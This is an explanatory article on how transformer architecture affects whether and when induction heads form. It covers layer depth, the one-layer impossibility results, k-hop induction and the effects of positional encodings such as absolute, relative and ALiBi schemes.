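# How Model Architecture Affects Whether and When Induction Heads Form

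## What an induction head does and what it needs from a model

An induction head is a component of a neural language model that completes repeated patterns. If an item A was followed by B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the induction head raises the model's predicted probability that B comes next. This works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data, so it differs from a stored table of which words tend to follow which. The name comes from inductive reasoning, since the head predicts that B will probably follow A again because it did before.

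Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found and named induction heads at the end of 2021, when Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed the weights of very small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A few months later, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked induction heads during the training of 34 models and argued that they may account for most of a model's ability to use its context. Induction heads have since become a standard example in the field. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use them as a case study in three chapters of *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks.

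Ordinary attention heads become induction heads during standard training, without being designed to, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. Whether they do, and how early, depends on the model's architecture, including how many layers it has, how it represents position, and what other components it contains.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the research concerns the transformer, the design behind most large language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. To predict the next token, it gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

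Each position in the text has its own vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Every layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel in which an early layer can write information to some directions and a later layer can read it from them.

A standard transformer alternates two kinds of layer. The MLP, or feed-forward layer, transforms each position's vector separately and moves nothing between positions. Attention layers do the moving, always from earlier positions to later ones. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head performs the same calculation with its own weights:

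1. From the residual stream x at each position, the head computes a query (W_Q x), a key (W_K x) and a value (W_V x).
2. At the current position i, it takes the dot product of the query with the key of every position j up to and including i. A softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one.
3. It averages the values with those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O, and adds it to the residual stream at position i.

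A head "attends to" a position when that position gets a large weight. The calculation has two separable parts. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The output and value matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there.

Dot products between token vectors don't depend on token order, so a transformer also needs a positional encoding. Absolute encodings label each position, while relative encodings build the distance between two positions into the attention score.

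### The two properties that define an induction head

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two behaviors on a repeated block of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, in which the head attends to the token that came right after the earlier copy of the current token. The second is copying, in which the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The tokens are random because in ordinary text a cruder head could look much the same by copying any earlier word that would fit grammatically.

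The prefix-matching score measures the first property. To compute it, the researchers generate 25 random tokens, repeat the block four times, put a start marker in front, and record the average share of the head's attention that goes to the token induction would predict. A perfect head would score 1. Their copying score compares how much the head raises the logit of the attended token with how much it raises logits in general, on a scale from −1 to 1.

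Real heads perform prefix matching and copying to varying degrees. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, a head that copies text literally scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. Another head in the same model, which also lines up words between English, French and German sentences, scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying; the researchers guess that later layers process its output further. Models with more than 16 layers contain a few heads with good prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores, and these do not count as induction heads.

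An induction head is defined only by its behaviour, not by how it comes to attend to the right place. This makes it possible to compare architectures that produce the behaviour through different mechanisms.

### A worked example

By induction, the token after the sequence X A B C A should be B. The simplest transformer that predicts this combines two heads in different layers.

The earlier one is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the position immediately before and copies the identity of the token there into the residual stream, which then holds information about both the current token and the previous one.

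| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | X | A | B | C | A |
| Mark from the previous-token head | none | preceded by X | preceded by A | preceded by B | preceded by C |
| Match with a query built from A | no | no | yes | no | no |

The later head is the induction head. At position 5 it forms its query from the token A. Its keys depend only on the marks, so the only matching key is at position 3, which is marked "preceded by A". If a match scores 5 and every other position scores 0, for example, the softmax gives position 3 a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 0.97. The OV circuit then uses the token at position 3, which is B, to add a vector to position 5 that raises the logit of B.

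At position 3, the head's key depends on the token before B, and its value depends on B. Olsson and colleagues note that the attended token's identity hardly affects where the head attends, although it is all that matters for the output.

In any architecture that forms induction heads, the key at the attended position must therefore carry the identity of the token before it. An induction head's attention score from position i to position j is roughly W(tᵢ, tⱼ₋₁), where t is the token at a position and W is high when its two arguments are the same token. By default, a head scores position j using the token at j rather than the token at j−1, so a query for A would find the earlier A and copy that. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* makes the same point by noting that the vectors at B and the second A initially have no information in common. This is why a standard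 transformer with a single attention layer does not form induction heads.

The mechanism has two steps. The association step marks each token with the identity of the token before it, and the retrieval step finds the token whose mark matches the current token and copies it to the output. In the example, the previous-token head performs association and the induction head performs retrieval. Retrieval has to search the whole context, but association needs only the previous token, so in principle a component other than an attention head could perform it.

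### How the two heads connect

The heads communicate through the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues classify their connections by which input of the later head they feed. In K-composition, the later head builds its keys from what an earlier head wrote, and in Q-composition it builds its queries from that output. In V-composition, it builds its values from that output, which changes what the later head moves without changing where it attends. The circuit in the worked example uses K-composition, since the induction head builds its keys from the marks written by the previous-token head. Recent accounts such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describe this as the typical form.

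Q-composition allows a different solution, and Olsson and colleagues report evidence of it in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. On X A B C A, a head in an earlier layer attends from position 5 to the first A and copies its position label, 2. The induction head's query adds one to that label, so the head attends to position 3, just after the first A. The keys carry positions instead of marks, so the requirement on the key holds strictly only for K-composition. This pointer method works only if the model stores position labels in the residual stream, where heads can copy them, and the models that Olsson and colleagues trained do not.

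The two-head account fits the two-layer attention-only transformer (one without MLPs) that Elhage and colleagues reverse-engineered very well. They expanded the QK circuit into separate terms and examined the one that compares the current token with the token before each position. In every induction head, this term strongly favoured pairs of identical tokens, and the OV circuit strongly favoured copying the attended token. The researchers had selected these heads for their large K-composition, but large K-composition could just as well have favoured mismatched tokens, so the result was a real test of the account.

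Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the account more directly in a comment that appears with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In other two-layer attention-only models, his team replaced each head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of that head's contribution to the loss survived. An exact previous-token pattern recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact matches) recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The previous-token head therefore follows the textbook pattern almost exactly, while roughly a quarter of the induction head's contribution comes from something looser than exact matching.

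Evidence from larger models is more limited. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removes previous-token heads from three open models with about a billion active parameters and measures top-1 accuracy on synthetic induction, the share of cases in which the model's leading guess is the correct repeat. Removing eight such heads from Pythia 1B lowered accuracy from 4.05% to zero, while removing a matched random set of heads left it at 4.40%. In OLMo 1B, accuracy fell from 1.00% to zero, compared with 2.20% for the random set. In OLMoE, it fell from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing random heads alone lowered it to 1.30%. Accuracy fell in all three models, as the two-head account predicts, but it started so low that these results are weak evidence of how much a capable model depends on the circuit.

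The two kinds of head can also form at the same time. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) tracked every head in a small model trained on a synthetic match-and-copy task. First-layer heads became previous-token heads and second-layer heads became induction heads, both around step 200, just as the loss dropped. This timing would be expected if neither kind of head is much use without the other on this task.

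### The phase change

In language models trained on ordinary text, induction heads also form abruptly. Olsson and colleagues tracked this with two measurements, the prefix-matching score of every head and the in-context learning score of the whole model. The in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. It is negative because later tokens are easier to predict with more context, and a more negative score means the model gains more from that context.

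In models with at least two layers, the size of the score stayed below 0.15 nats (units of loss measured with the natural logarithm) early in training. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the geometric mean of the probability the model gives the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. The researchers call this window the phase change. One-layer models went through it only when modified to mix the previous token's key into each key.

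Individual predictions changed as expected from induction. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

The timing alone does not prove that induction heads cause the whole improvement in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that models learn at this point to compose layers in general, and that induction heads are only one result. Their evidence is stronger for small attention-only models, where removing induction heads at test time eliminated almost all in-context learning. For small models with MLPs, they call the same kind of evidence only suggestive that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They did not run these removals on their full-scale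 models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The prefix-matching score is a more direct measure of whether an architecture forms induction heads than the in-context learning score, which could also improve for other reasons.

Olsson and colleagues place the phase change in their small models at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, earlier than the paper's headline window, so no single token count marks when induction heads form. Comparisons between designs are more informative than absolute timings, because all models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order. However, each model was trained only once, so there is no way to judge how much of a small difference in timing is due to chance.

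## Why one ordinary attention layer is not enough

The number of attention layers affects induction heads more clearly than any other design choice. The attention formula shows why ordinary transformers with one attention layer never form them, while those with two or more do.

### What the score depends on

In a one-layer model, the heads read a residual stream that holds very little. At position i it contains an encoding of the token there, tᵢ, and in some models an encoding of the position number i. If xᵢ is this vector, a head's score for attending from position i to position j is

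s(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

The query depends on tᵢ and i, and the key depends on tⱼ and j. A relative positional encoding adds a term that depends on the distance i − j. The score therefore depends only on tᵢ, tⱼ, i and j, and not on the token at position j − 1, which retrieval requires.

Two short sequences show the consequence.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
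| A B D C A | A | B | D | C | A | B |
| D B A C A | D | B | A | C | A | C |

The sequences A B D C A and D B A C A both have B at position 2, C at position 4 and A at position 5, so the attention scores s(5, 2) and s(5, 4) are the same in both. Within each sequence, the softmax divides the exponential of every score by the same sum, which cancels in the ratio of two weights. The weight on B divided by the weight on C is therefore e raised to the power s(5, 2) − s(5, 4) in both sequences. So a head that puts more weight on B than on C in the first sequence also does so in the second, where C is the right answer.

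Adding heads to the layer does not solve the problem, because all of them compute their scores in parallel from the same vectors. Elhage and colleagues found a head in a one-layer model that attends to either the current token or the previous one, so a single layer can learn something close to the association step. But that head's output reaches the residual stream only after the other heads in the layer have formed their keys, so retrieval needs a later attention layer that can read it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that, conversely, a two-layer model whose heads do not compose is equivalent to a one-layer model with extra heads.

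### Skip-trigrams

One-layer attention-only models make some use of their context. Elhage and colleagues expanded the equations of such a model into a sum of terms. One term goes straight from the current token to the logits and can only represent bigram statistics, which describe how often one token follows another in the training data. Each head adds another term, made of two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table gives how strongly each current token attends to each earlier token, and the OV table gives how attending to an earlier token changes the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

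Together, the two tables store patterns called skip-trigrams, which have the form "A … B C". If A appeared somewhere earlier and the current token is B, the model raises or lowers the probability that C comes next. For example, an earlier "Israel" followed by a current "K" raises the probability of "nes", because "K" and "nes" begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

The QK table relates only A to B, and the OV table relates only A to C, so a head cannot treat each combination of three tokens separately. This causes predictable errors. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights.

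Most heads in the one-layer model use their capacity for copying, which means raising the probability of whatever token they attend to. By a measure based on the eigenvalues of the OV table, 10 of the 12 were copying heads. For example, an earlier "lambda" makes the model more likely to write "\lambda" after a dollar sign, as in LaTeX.

An attention head in a one-layer model can perform a crude form of in-context learning by copying a token from the context, but which token it copies depends on training statistics about what could plausibly follow the current one. After X A B C A, the model can favour B if B commonly follows A in the training data, but not because B followed A earlier in the sequence. This strategy fails on a repeated block of random tokens, where training statistics don't help.

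In one special case, a one-layer model does come close to induction. Many tokenizers store " Ralph" with its leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". When the current token is "R", a head can attend to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". This works because the earlier token contains both the start of the word and its continuation, so the head does not need to know what came before that token.

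A one-layer model can express somewhat more than a list of independent skip-trigrams. Elhage and colleagues note that the softmax makes each attention weight depend on every token the head could attend to, so a token that draws strong attention takes weight away from the others. But this effect cannot change the ratio between the weights on B and C in the example above.

### The layer sweep

Olsson and colleagues tested the effect of depth by training attention-only models with one to six layers. Each had a residual stream of 768 dimensions, 12 heads per layer, a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and a context window of 8,192 tokens. They trained each model for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, on filtered web text and books with some Python code. They saved a snapshot of each model every 50 steps so they could locate the phase change precisely.

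Every model except the one-layer model went through the phase change. In the one-layer model no induction heads formed, in-context learning never improved substantially, and the loss curve had no bump. The deeper models' loss curves first separated from the one-layer curve during the phase change.

The researchers saw the same difference between one-layer and deeper models in a measurement that does not involve attention heads. They recorded each snapshot's loss on 10,000 individual tokens and projected the results onto the two directions along which the models varied most. The deeper models changed direction abruptly during the phase change, but the one-layer model did not.

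The learning rate schedule is a possible confound, because the learning rate was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlap with the phase change in these models. However, the one-layer model followed the same schedule and had no phase change, so the schedule alone cannot have caused the phase change.

Adding a second layer matters far more for in-context learning than adding any later one. After the phase change, a two-layer model has roughly the same in-context learning score as a model with 13 billion parameters. The larger model still predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. Olsson and colleagues also suggest that the lack of induction heads in one-layer transformers could explain why Kaplan and colleagues found that these models do not follow the scaling laws that relate model size to loss in deeper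 ones.

The sweep alone is weak evidence about the cause, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many ways. For example, head count rises with depth in this series, from 12 in a one-layer model to 24 in a two-layer model. The modified one-layer models mentioned earlier do go through the phase change, which is more direct evidence.

In replications, the heads appear in the expected layers. The Redwood Research team found that induction heads appeared reliably in the two-layer models from the tests described earlier, with previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. The team also traced how the previous-token head copies the previous token's identity into a separate part of the residual stream, and how the induction head's QK circuit translates it back for comparison with the current token.

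Tom Lieberum looked for heads with the same behaviour in the public GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found candidates mostly from the middle layers onwards.

### A test with in-context bigrams

Ordinary text mixes many kinds of prediction, so a model's loss does not show how often it gets induction right. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) isolates induction with a synthetic task. The sequences use a vocabulary of 65 characters and mostly follow the bigram statistics of a small Shakespeare dataset. But in each sequence, a few trigger characters are always followed by particular output characters, which are redrawn for each sequence. A model can learn the Shakespeare statistics during training, but it can learn what follows a trigger only from the current sequence.

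In experiments on transformers with one head per layer, a one-layer model reached about 55% accuracy on the output characters, counting only those after a trigger's first appearance. A two-layer model reached over 99% when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when the triggers also changed between sequences. Its attention maps showed the expected two-head mechanism.

The one-layer model still got about half of these predictions right. This may be because an output character recurs every time its trigger does, so a model that copies frequent characters from the context will sometimes be right by chance. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the gap between one and two layers may arise because a single attention layer has difficulty modelling three-way interactions. Induction involves three tokens (the current one, the one to be copied and the one before it), and an attention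 score in a single layer depends on only two of them.

These models also contained MLPs, so the limit is not a peculiarity of attention-only transformers.

### A lower bound on one-layer models

The argument from the score formula shows that one head in one layer cannot attend to the right place. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove a limit that also applies to one-layer strategies using many heads or a powerful component after them. In their version of the task, the model must output at each position the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or a special symbol if there is no earlier copy.

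Their theorem concerns sequences of length n over an alphabet of three symbols. If a one-layer transformer with h heads, embedding dimension m and p bits of precision solves the task, then

hmp = Ω(n)

The product of the number of heads, width and precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. This holds even when the queries, keys and values can be any functions of a token's position and embedding, not only the linear maps of a real transformer. The function that turns the layer's output into a prediction can also be arbitrary, such as an MLP of any size.

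The proof turns a one-layer transformer into a way for two people to communicate, then applies a known lower limit on how much they must send each other. It has five steps.

1. **The communication problem.** Alice has a string of k bits, f₁ to f_k, and Bob has an index i*. Alice sends Bob a single message, and Bob must then state the bit f at position i*. Alice does not know which bit Bob wants, so her message must contain at least k bits. With fewer, two different strings would share a message, and Bob would answer wrongly for one of them when asked about a bit where they differ.

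2. **The sequence.** Alice and Bob imagine a sequence of length n = 2k + 1 in which Bob's symbols alternate with Alice's bits: e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?. Bob's symbol is "?" at his index i* and 0 everywhere else. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The final "?" has one earlier copy, which sits just before the bit Bob wants. The correct induction output at the last position is therefore the answer to Bob's question.

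3. **Splitting the attention sum.** At the last position, a head computes a weighted average of the values at all positions. The query there always comes from "?", so Alice and Bob both know it. The score of each of Alice's positions depends only on that query, on her bit and on the position number. She can calculate her positions' contributions without knowing any of Bob's symbols, and Bob can calculate the contributions of his own positions and of the final "?".

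4. **The message.** For each head, Alice sends the weighted average of the values at her positions, which is a vector of m numbers, and the logarithm of the sum of her unnormalised weights. Bob combines these with his own totals to get the head's output. If Alice rounds every number to 3p bits of precision, Bob's result is accurate to within 2⁻ᵖ, which is the accuracy the model itself needs.

5. **Counting bits.** Each head costs at most Cmp bits for some constant C, so Alice sends at most Chmp bits in total. Bob now has the layer's output at the last position and can read off the answer. Since Alice must send at least k bits, hmp is at least k/C, which equals (n − 1)/(2C).

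The third step would fail for a two-layer model. After one attention layer, the key at Alice's position can contain information about the symbol before it, which belongs to Bob, so Alice could no longer calculate her share alone. A relative positional encoding would not help a one-layer model in this way, because Alice knows how far each of her positions is from the end, so she could still calculate her share alone.

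A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a constant number of heads, constant width, and precision that grows as log n, provided the alphabet has at most n symbols. A size of order log n is therefore enough for two layers, while one layer needs a size of order n, which is exponentially larger.

### What the bound leaves possible

The theorem does not rule out one-layer models that are large relative to their context. Olsson and colleagues trained a one-layer model with 12 heads and a width of 768. At 16 bits per number, its product hmp is 147,456, whereas the theorem requires at most about 4,096 for a context of 8,192 tokens. The bound therefore does not explain why this model failed. It failed because a real attention layer is more restricted than the theorem requires, with linear maps and a simple sum of head outputs. The theorem shows, however, that no choice of queries, keys and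 values could solve the task in one layer of fixed size as the context keeps growing.

A large enough one-layer model could solve the task without searching the context. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) note in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that a transformer with as many embedding dimensions as context tokens can gather the entire input into a single vector. Its output MLP can then compute any function of that input, including the induction answer. Such a model could spread its attention evenly over all positions, so its heads would have low prefix-matching scores and would not count as induction heads, even though it completed every pattern correctly.

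The theorem also requires the right answer on every possible sequence, so it does not directly limit a model that is right most of the time. For example, the one-layer model of Bietti and colleagues reached about 55% accuracy.

The other way to avoid the bound is to change the layer. The proof assumes that a position's key depends only on that position's token and number. If the key also includes the previous token, Alice's share of the sum depends on Bob's symbols, so the proof no longer applies.

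### Matching longer patterns with two layers

Two layers are enough to match one previous token, but real heads often match more. Redwood's tests found two-token matches, and Olsson and colleagues often saw heads that loosely match several preceding tokens. Theorists have studied whether longer matches require extra layers.

Researchers study induction heads using Markov chains. In a Markov chain of order k, the next symbol in a random sequence depends only on the last k symbols. A model that is not given the chain's probabilities can estimate them by finding every earlier place where the last k symbols occurred and counting what came next. An attention head does this if it attends most strongly to positions whose k preceding symbols match the final k symbols of the sequence. With k = 1, this is an ordinary induction head, except that it averages over all earlier matches.

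Earlier constructions for chains of any order needed either a third layer or more heads. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough. The table compares the constructions, with parameter counts calculated from the paper's formulas for order 3, a vocabulary of 10 symbols and a sequence length of 100.

| Construction | Attention layers | Heads per layer | Parameters |
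|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | 2 | k | 240,900 |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | 3 | 1 | 66,465 |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | 2 | 1 | 42,651 |

All three constructions extend the association step so that each position carries a summary of several tokens. At each position n, the three-layer version uses a summary of the k tokens ending at n as the query and a summary of the k tokens before n as the key. Each summary is a weighted average of token vectors. The weight triples with each step back, so the summary preserves the order of the tokens. The last layer attends to positions whose key summary matches the current query summary.

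The three-layer version uses one attention layer for each summary and a third for matching. Since neither summary depends on the other, two heads in the same layer can compute them, which reduces the depth to two layers but requires an extra head. The single-head version has one first-layer head, which computes only the key summary, and the MLP after it derives the query summary. Because the oldest token in the key summary has more weight than all the others combined, the MLP can isolate it, subtract it, and add the current token.

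This result shows that a two-layer model can represent the solution, but training may not find it. The paper's proof about training covers only first-order chains and a reduced model in which gradient descent adjusts the positional weights and one attention parameter while the rest is already close to optimal. In an experiment on third-order chains with a trained two-layer model that had one head per layer, the first head's attention increased over the three preceding tokens and was zero beyond them, as in the construction, and the second layer's attention closely resembled the ideal pattern.

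### Chains of induction steps

More than two layers become useful when one induction step depends on the result of another. Sanford and colleagues study k-hop induction, which repeats the lookup k times. In the sequence `b a e b c a b e b d e a`, the last token is `a`. The most recent earlier `a` is followed by `b`, so one hop gives `b`. The second hop finds the most recent `b` before that one and gives the token after it, `c`.

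Sanford and colleagues construct a transformer with one head per layer and constant width that solves the k-hop task in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. One hop takes two layers, as usual, and 16 hops take six, far fewer than a direct approach that uses one layer for each hop. The depth grows slowly because positions can combine their results. If every position already stores where two hops lead, it can attend to that destination and copy where two hops lead from there, which gives four hops in one extra layer.

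They also give evidence that the depth cannot grow much more slowly than this, at least when k grows as a power of the context length and the model's width times its number of heads stays smaller than k. The proof relies on an unproven but widely used conjecture from distributed computing that many machines with limited memory need a number of communication rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes.

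Trained models followed the predicted pattern. The researchers trained transformers with two to six layers and 500,000 to 5 million parameters on sequences of 100 tokens from an alphabet of four symbols. They trained each model on all hop counts from 0 to 16 at once. The four-layer model did well up to 4 hops, the five-layer model up to 8 and the six-layer model up to 16. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate lookups in the construction.

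A one-layer model can partly make up for its lack of depth by writing intermediate tokens before its answer, a technique called chain of thought. Sanford and colleagues prove that such a model needs at least k intermediate tokens for k hops unless its size grows in proportion to N/k⁶, where N is the context length. A number of intermediate tokens proportional to k is enough.

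## How a head learns to attend one token back under each positional encoding

A previous-token head has to attend one position back regardless of which tokens are there, so it relies on the positional encoding to find that position. Each encoding represents position differently, which affects how sharply the head can attend to the previous token and how easily it learns to do so.

The table below gives the score that a first-layer head computes under each positional encoding, omitting a constant scaling factor. Here eᵢ is the vector of the token at position i, and d = i − j is the distance from the current position i back to position j. A previous-token head needs its highest score at d = 1.

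| Scheme | Score for attending from i to j | Value copied from j |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute vectors added to the embeddings | W_Q(eᵢ + pᵢ) · W_K(eⱼ + pⱼ) | W_V(eⱼ + pⱼ) |
| Absolute vectors added to queries and keys only | W_Q(eᵢ + pᵢ) · W_K(eⱼ + pⱼ) | W_V eⱼ |
| Relative vectors | W_Q eᵢ · W_K(eⱼ + r_d) | W_V eⱼ |
| ALiBi | W_Q eᵢ · W_K eⱼ − m·d | W_V eⱼ |
| Rotary (RoPE) | (Rⁱ W_Q eᵢ) · (Rʲ W_K eⱼ) | W_V eⱼ |
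| None | W_Q eᵢ · W_K eⱼ | W_V eⱼ |

Here pᵢ is a vector for position i, r_d is a vector for distance d, m is a fixed positive number, and Rⁱ is a rotation whose angle grows with i.

### Absolute position vectors

The original transformer and GPT-2 both add a position vector to each token's embedding at the input. The attention score from position i to position j is then the sum of four terms. One depends on the two tokens, two depend on a token and a position, and the last, W_Q pᵢ · W_K pⱼ, depends on the two positions. A previous-token head makes the last term large when j = i − 1 and keeps the others small.

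Suppose for simplicity that the position vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Let W_Q leave its input unchanged, and let W_K be the sum of p_t p_{t−1}ᵀ over all positions t, which turns each position vector into the next one. The key at position j is then p_{j+1}, which matches the query pᵢ only when j = i − 1. Bietti and colleagues use this matrix when they build an induction head by hand. The matrix works as a lookup table with a separate entry for each pair of neighbouring positions, so a context of 256 tokens needs 255 entries.

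A head has less to learn when the position vectors follow a regular pattern. The original transformer used fixed vectors made of pairs (cos θt, sin θt) at many frequencies θ. Rotating each pair by its own θ turns the vector for position t into the vector for t + 1, whatever t is. A head can therefore use the same rotation everywhere instead of learning a separate match for each position, and the positional score depends only on distance. GPT-2 learns its position vectors from a random start, so they aren't guaranteed to follow such a pattern.

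Because the vectors go into the embeddings, they also reach the values, which makes the pointer method described earlier possible.

In 2020, Ofir Press and colleagues proposed a variant in their Shortformer model that adds the position vectors in every layer, but only where a head computes its queries and keys. Olsson and colleagues used a similar scheme in their small models. A head can still compare positions as before, so the same matrix produces the previous-token pattern. But the head now copies the token's identity without its position, so it cannot use the pointer method.

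### Relative position vectors

A relative positional encoding gives the head the distance between tokens directly. The first one, from 2018, added to each key a trainable vector for its distance from the query. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) studies a simplified version with random, fixed vectors, which the model adds to the token's embedding before it computes the key.

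A head can attend to the previous token if W_K is the sum of e_k r₁ᵀ over all tokens k. This matrix maps the vector for distance 1 to the sum of all the token vectors. The current token's query always matches one term in that sum, so the position one back gets a high attention score.

This matrix is also a lookup table, but with one entry for each token instead of each position. Once the model has learned that "the" should attend one token back, it does so at both position 5 and position 5,000, but it has learned nothing about tokens it has never seen. With absolute position vectors, an entry for positions 4 and 5 works for any tokens that appear there, but doesn't carry over to other positions.

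### How the association forms during training

Both lookup tables can represent the pattern, but the head still has to learn it during training. Bietti and colleagues analysed the first step of this process for absolute vectors, and Wang and Sato repeated the analysis for relative ones.

Both analyses use a two-layer attention-only transformer and a simplified version of the trigger task described earlier. One trigger token appears twice in a sequence of T tokens, the second time at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed it the first time. The rest of the sequence is random. The second layer's output matrix, the second layer's key matrix and the first layer's key matrix start at zero. Each takes one step of gradient descent, in that order, while all the other matrices stay fixed.

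With absolute vectors, the step gives the first-layer key matrix an association between each position t and the position before it. Its strength is roughly proportional to

(1/t) · [P(t − 1) · (1 − 1/t) + a term of order 1/V]

where P(t − 1) is the probability that the trigger first appears at position t − 1, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The association therefore weakens as 1/t with position.

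The factor 1/t arises because the first-layer key matrix starts at zero, so the head at position t initially spreads its attention evenly over t positions. The previous token contributes only 1/t of what the head copies, so changing the attention it receives has an effect on the loss of order 1/t. Without P, (1/t)(1 − 1/t) is 0.09 at position 10 and about 0.005 at position 200, which is 18 times smaller. The factor P often makes the difference larger, because a randomly occurring trigger is more likely to first appear early in the sequence than late.

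With relative vectors, the same step produces an association between each token and distance 1, with a strength roughly proportional to

Σ_t P(t − 1) / t

The factor 1/t remains, but it is now inside a sum over all positions. The early positions, where the signal is strong, train the same association that the head uses at late positions. The result is the same for every token position and every token in the vocabulary.

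Even when the association has constant strength, attention to the previous token falls as the context grows, because the softmax divides the weight among more positions. If the previous token scores τ and every other token scores 0, the weight on the previous token at position t is e^τ / (e^τ + t − 1). With τ = 1, this is 0.40 at position 5 and 0.01 at position 256. Reaching 0.9 at position 256 takes a τ of about 7.7, which puts nearly all the weight on the previous token at position 10. Training with relative vectors therefore has to make one association strong enough for the longest context, while training with absolute vectors has to make a separate association strong enough at each position.

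A weak previous-token head also biases the retrieval step towards early patterns. Wang and Sato consider a trigger q that appears twice, followed by v₁ at position t₁ and later by v₂ at position t₂. With τ = 1, the retrieval score is e/(t₁ + e − 1) for v₁ and (1 + e)/(t₂ + e − 1) for v₂, where the extra 1 comes from the first q, which the previous-token head's average at t₂ also includes. If t₁ = 10 and t₂ = 50, the scores are 0.23 and 0.07. The earlier continuation scores higher because the average at t₁ covers fewer tokens and so dilutes q less. When the associations are strong, this bias disappears, and the prediction depends on how often each continuation followed q.

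### Tests on late positions

Training beyond one gradient step could in principle strengthen the late associations under absolute vectors. Wang and Sato tested this by training two-layer transformers on trigger sequences of 256 tokens and checking, for each association the previous-token head should contain, whether the first-layer key matrix scored the correct partner highest. The model with relative vectors had learned over 90% of its associations. The model with absolute vectors had failed to learn most of its associations between positions 128 and 256, even though it had trained on sequences that long.

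In such a model, induction fails if a trigger first appears after position 128. The token after it never gets a proper mark, so the second layer has nothing to match when the trigger appears again.

In another experiment, the researchers trained on 128 tokens, tested on 256, and reported accuracy and an attention score for the previous-token pattern.

| Encoding | Accuracy, t < 128 | Accuracy, t < 256 | Attention score, t < 128 | Attention score, t < 256 |
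|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.828 | 0.793 | 0.546 | 0.198 |
| Relative | 0.873 | 0.897 | 0.951 | 0.934 |

The drop under absolute vectors is less informative here than in the first experiment, because the model had never trained on positions beyond 128 and could not extrapolate from random position vectors. The low score within the training range is more informative. The absolute model's accuracy fell much less than its attention score, so it probably got many predictions right without a sharp previous-token head.

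Wang and Sato note that a head using the relative scheme has no association for tokens from outside the training distribution, so the induction mechanism does not activate on them, while a head based on absolute positions still attends to the previous token. This is probably a minor problem for a large language model, which sees nearly all of its vocabulary during training. The problem also depends on tokens having unrelated vectors. If all the queries shared a component, the head could associate distance 1 with that component once and handle every token, including new ones.

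### ALiBi

ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which Press and colleagues introduced in 2021, subtracts m·d from every attention score instead of using position vectors. Here d is the distance between the two tokens, and m is a slope that differs between heads and stays fixed during training. In a layer with eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256.

The penalty favours nearby tokens, but it is zero for the current token and m for the previous one. If the tokens made no difference to the score, every head would attend most to itself. A previous-token head therefore has to use the tokens themselves to avoid its own position. It can do this with query and key matrices that produce a negative score, −c, whenever the two tokens are the same, and zero otherwise. Its scores are then:

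- the current token: −c
- the previous token: −m
- the token two back: −2m, and so on

The previous token has the highest score as long as c is greater than m. Earlier copies of the current token also have c subtracted from their scores, which does no harm because the head should ignore them.

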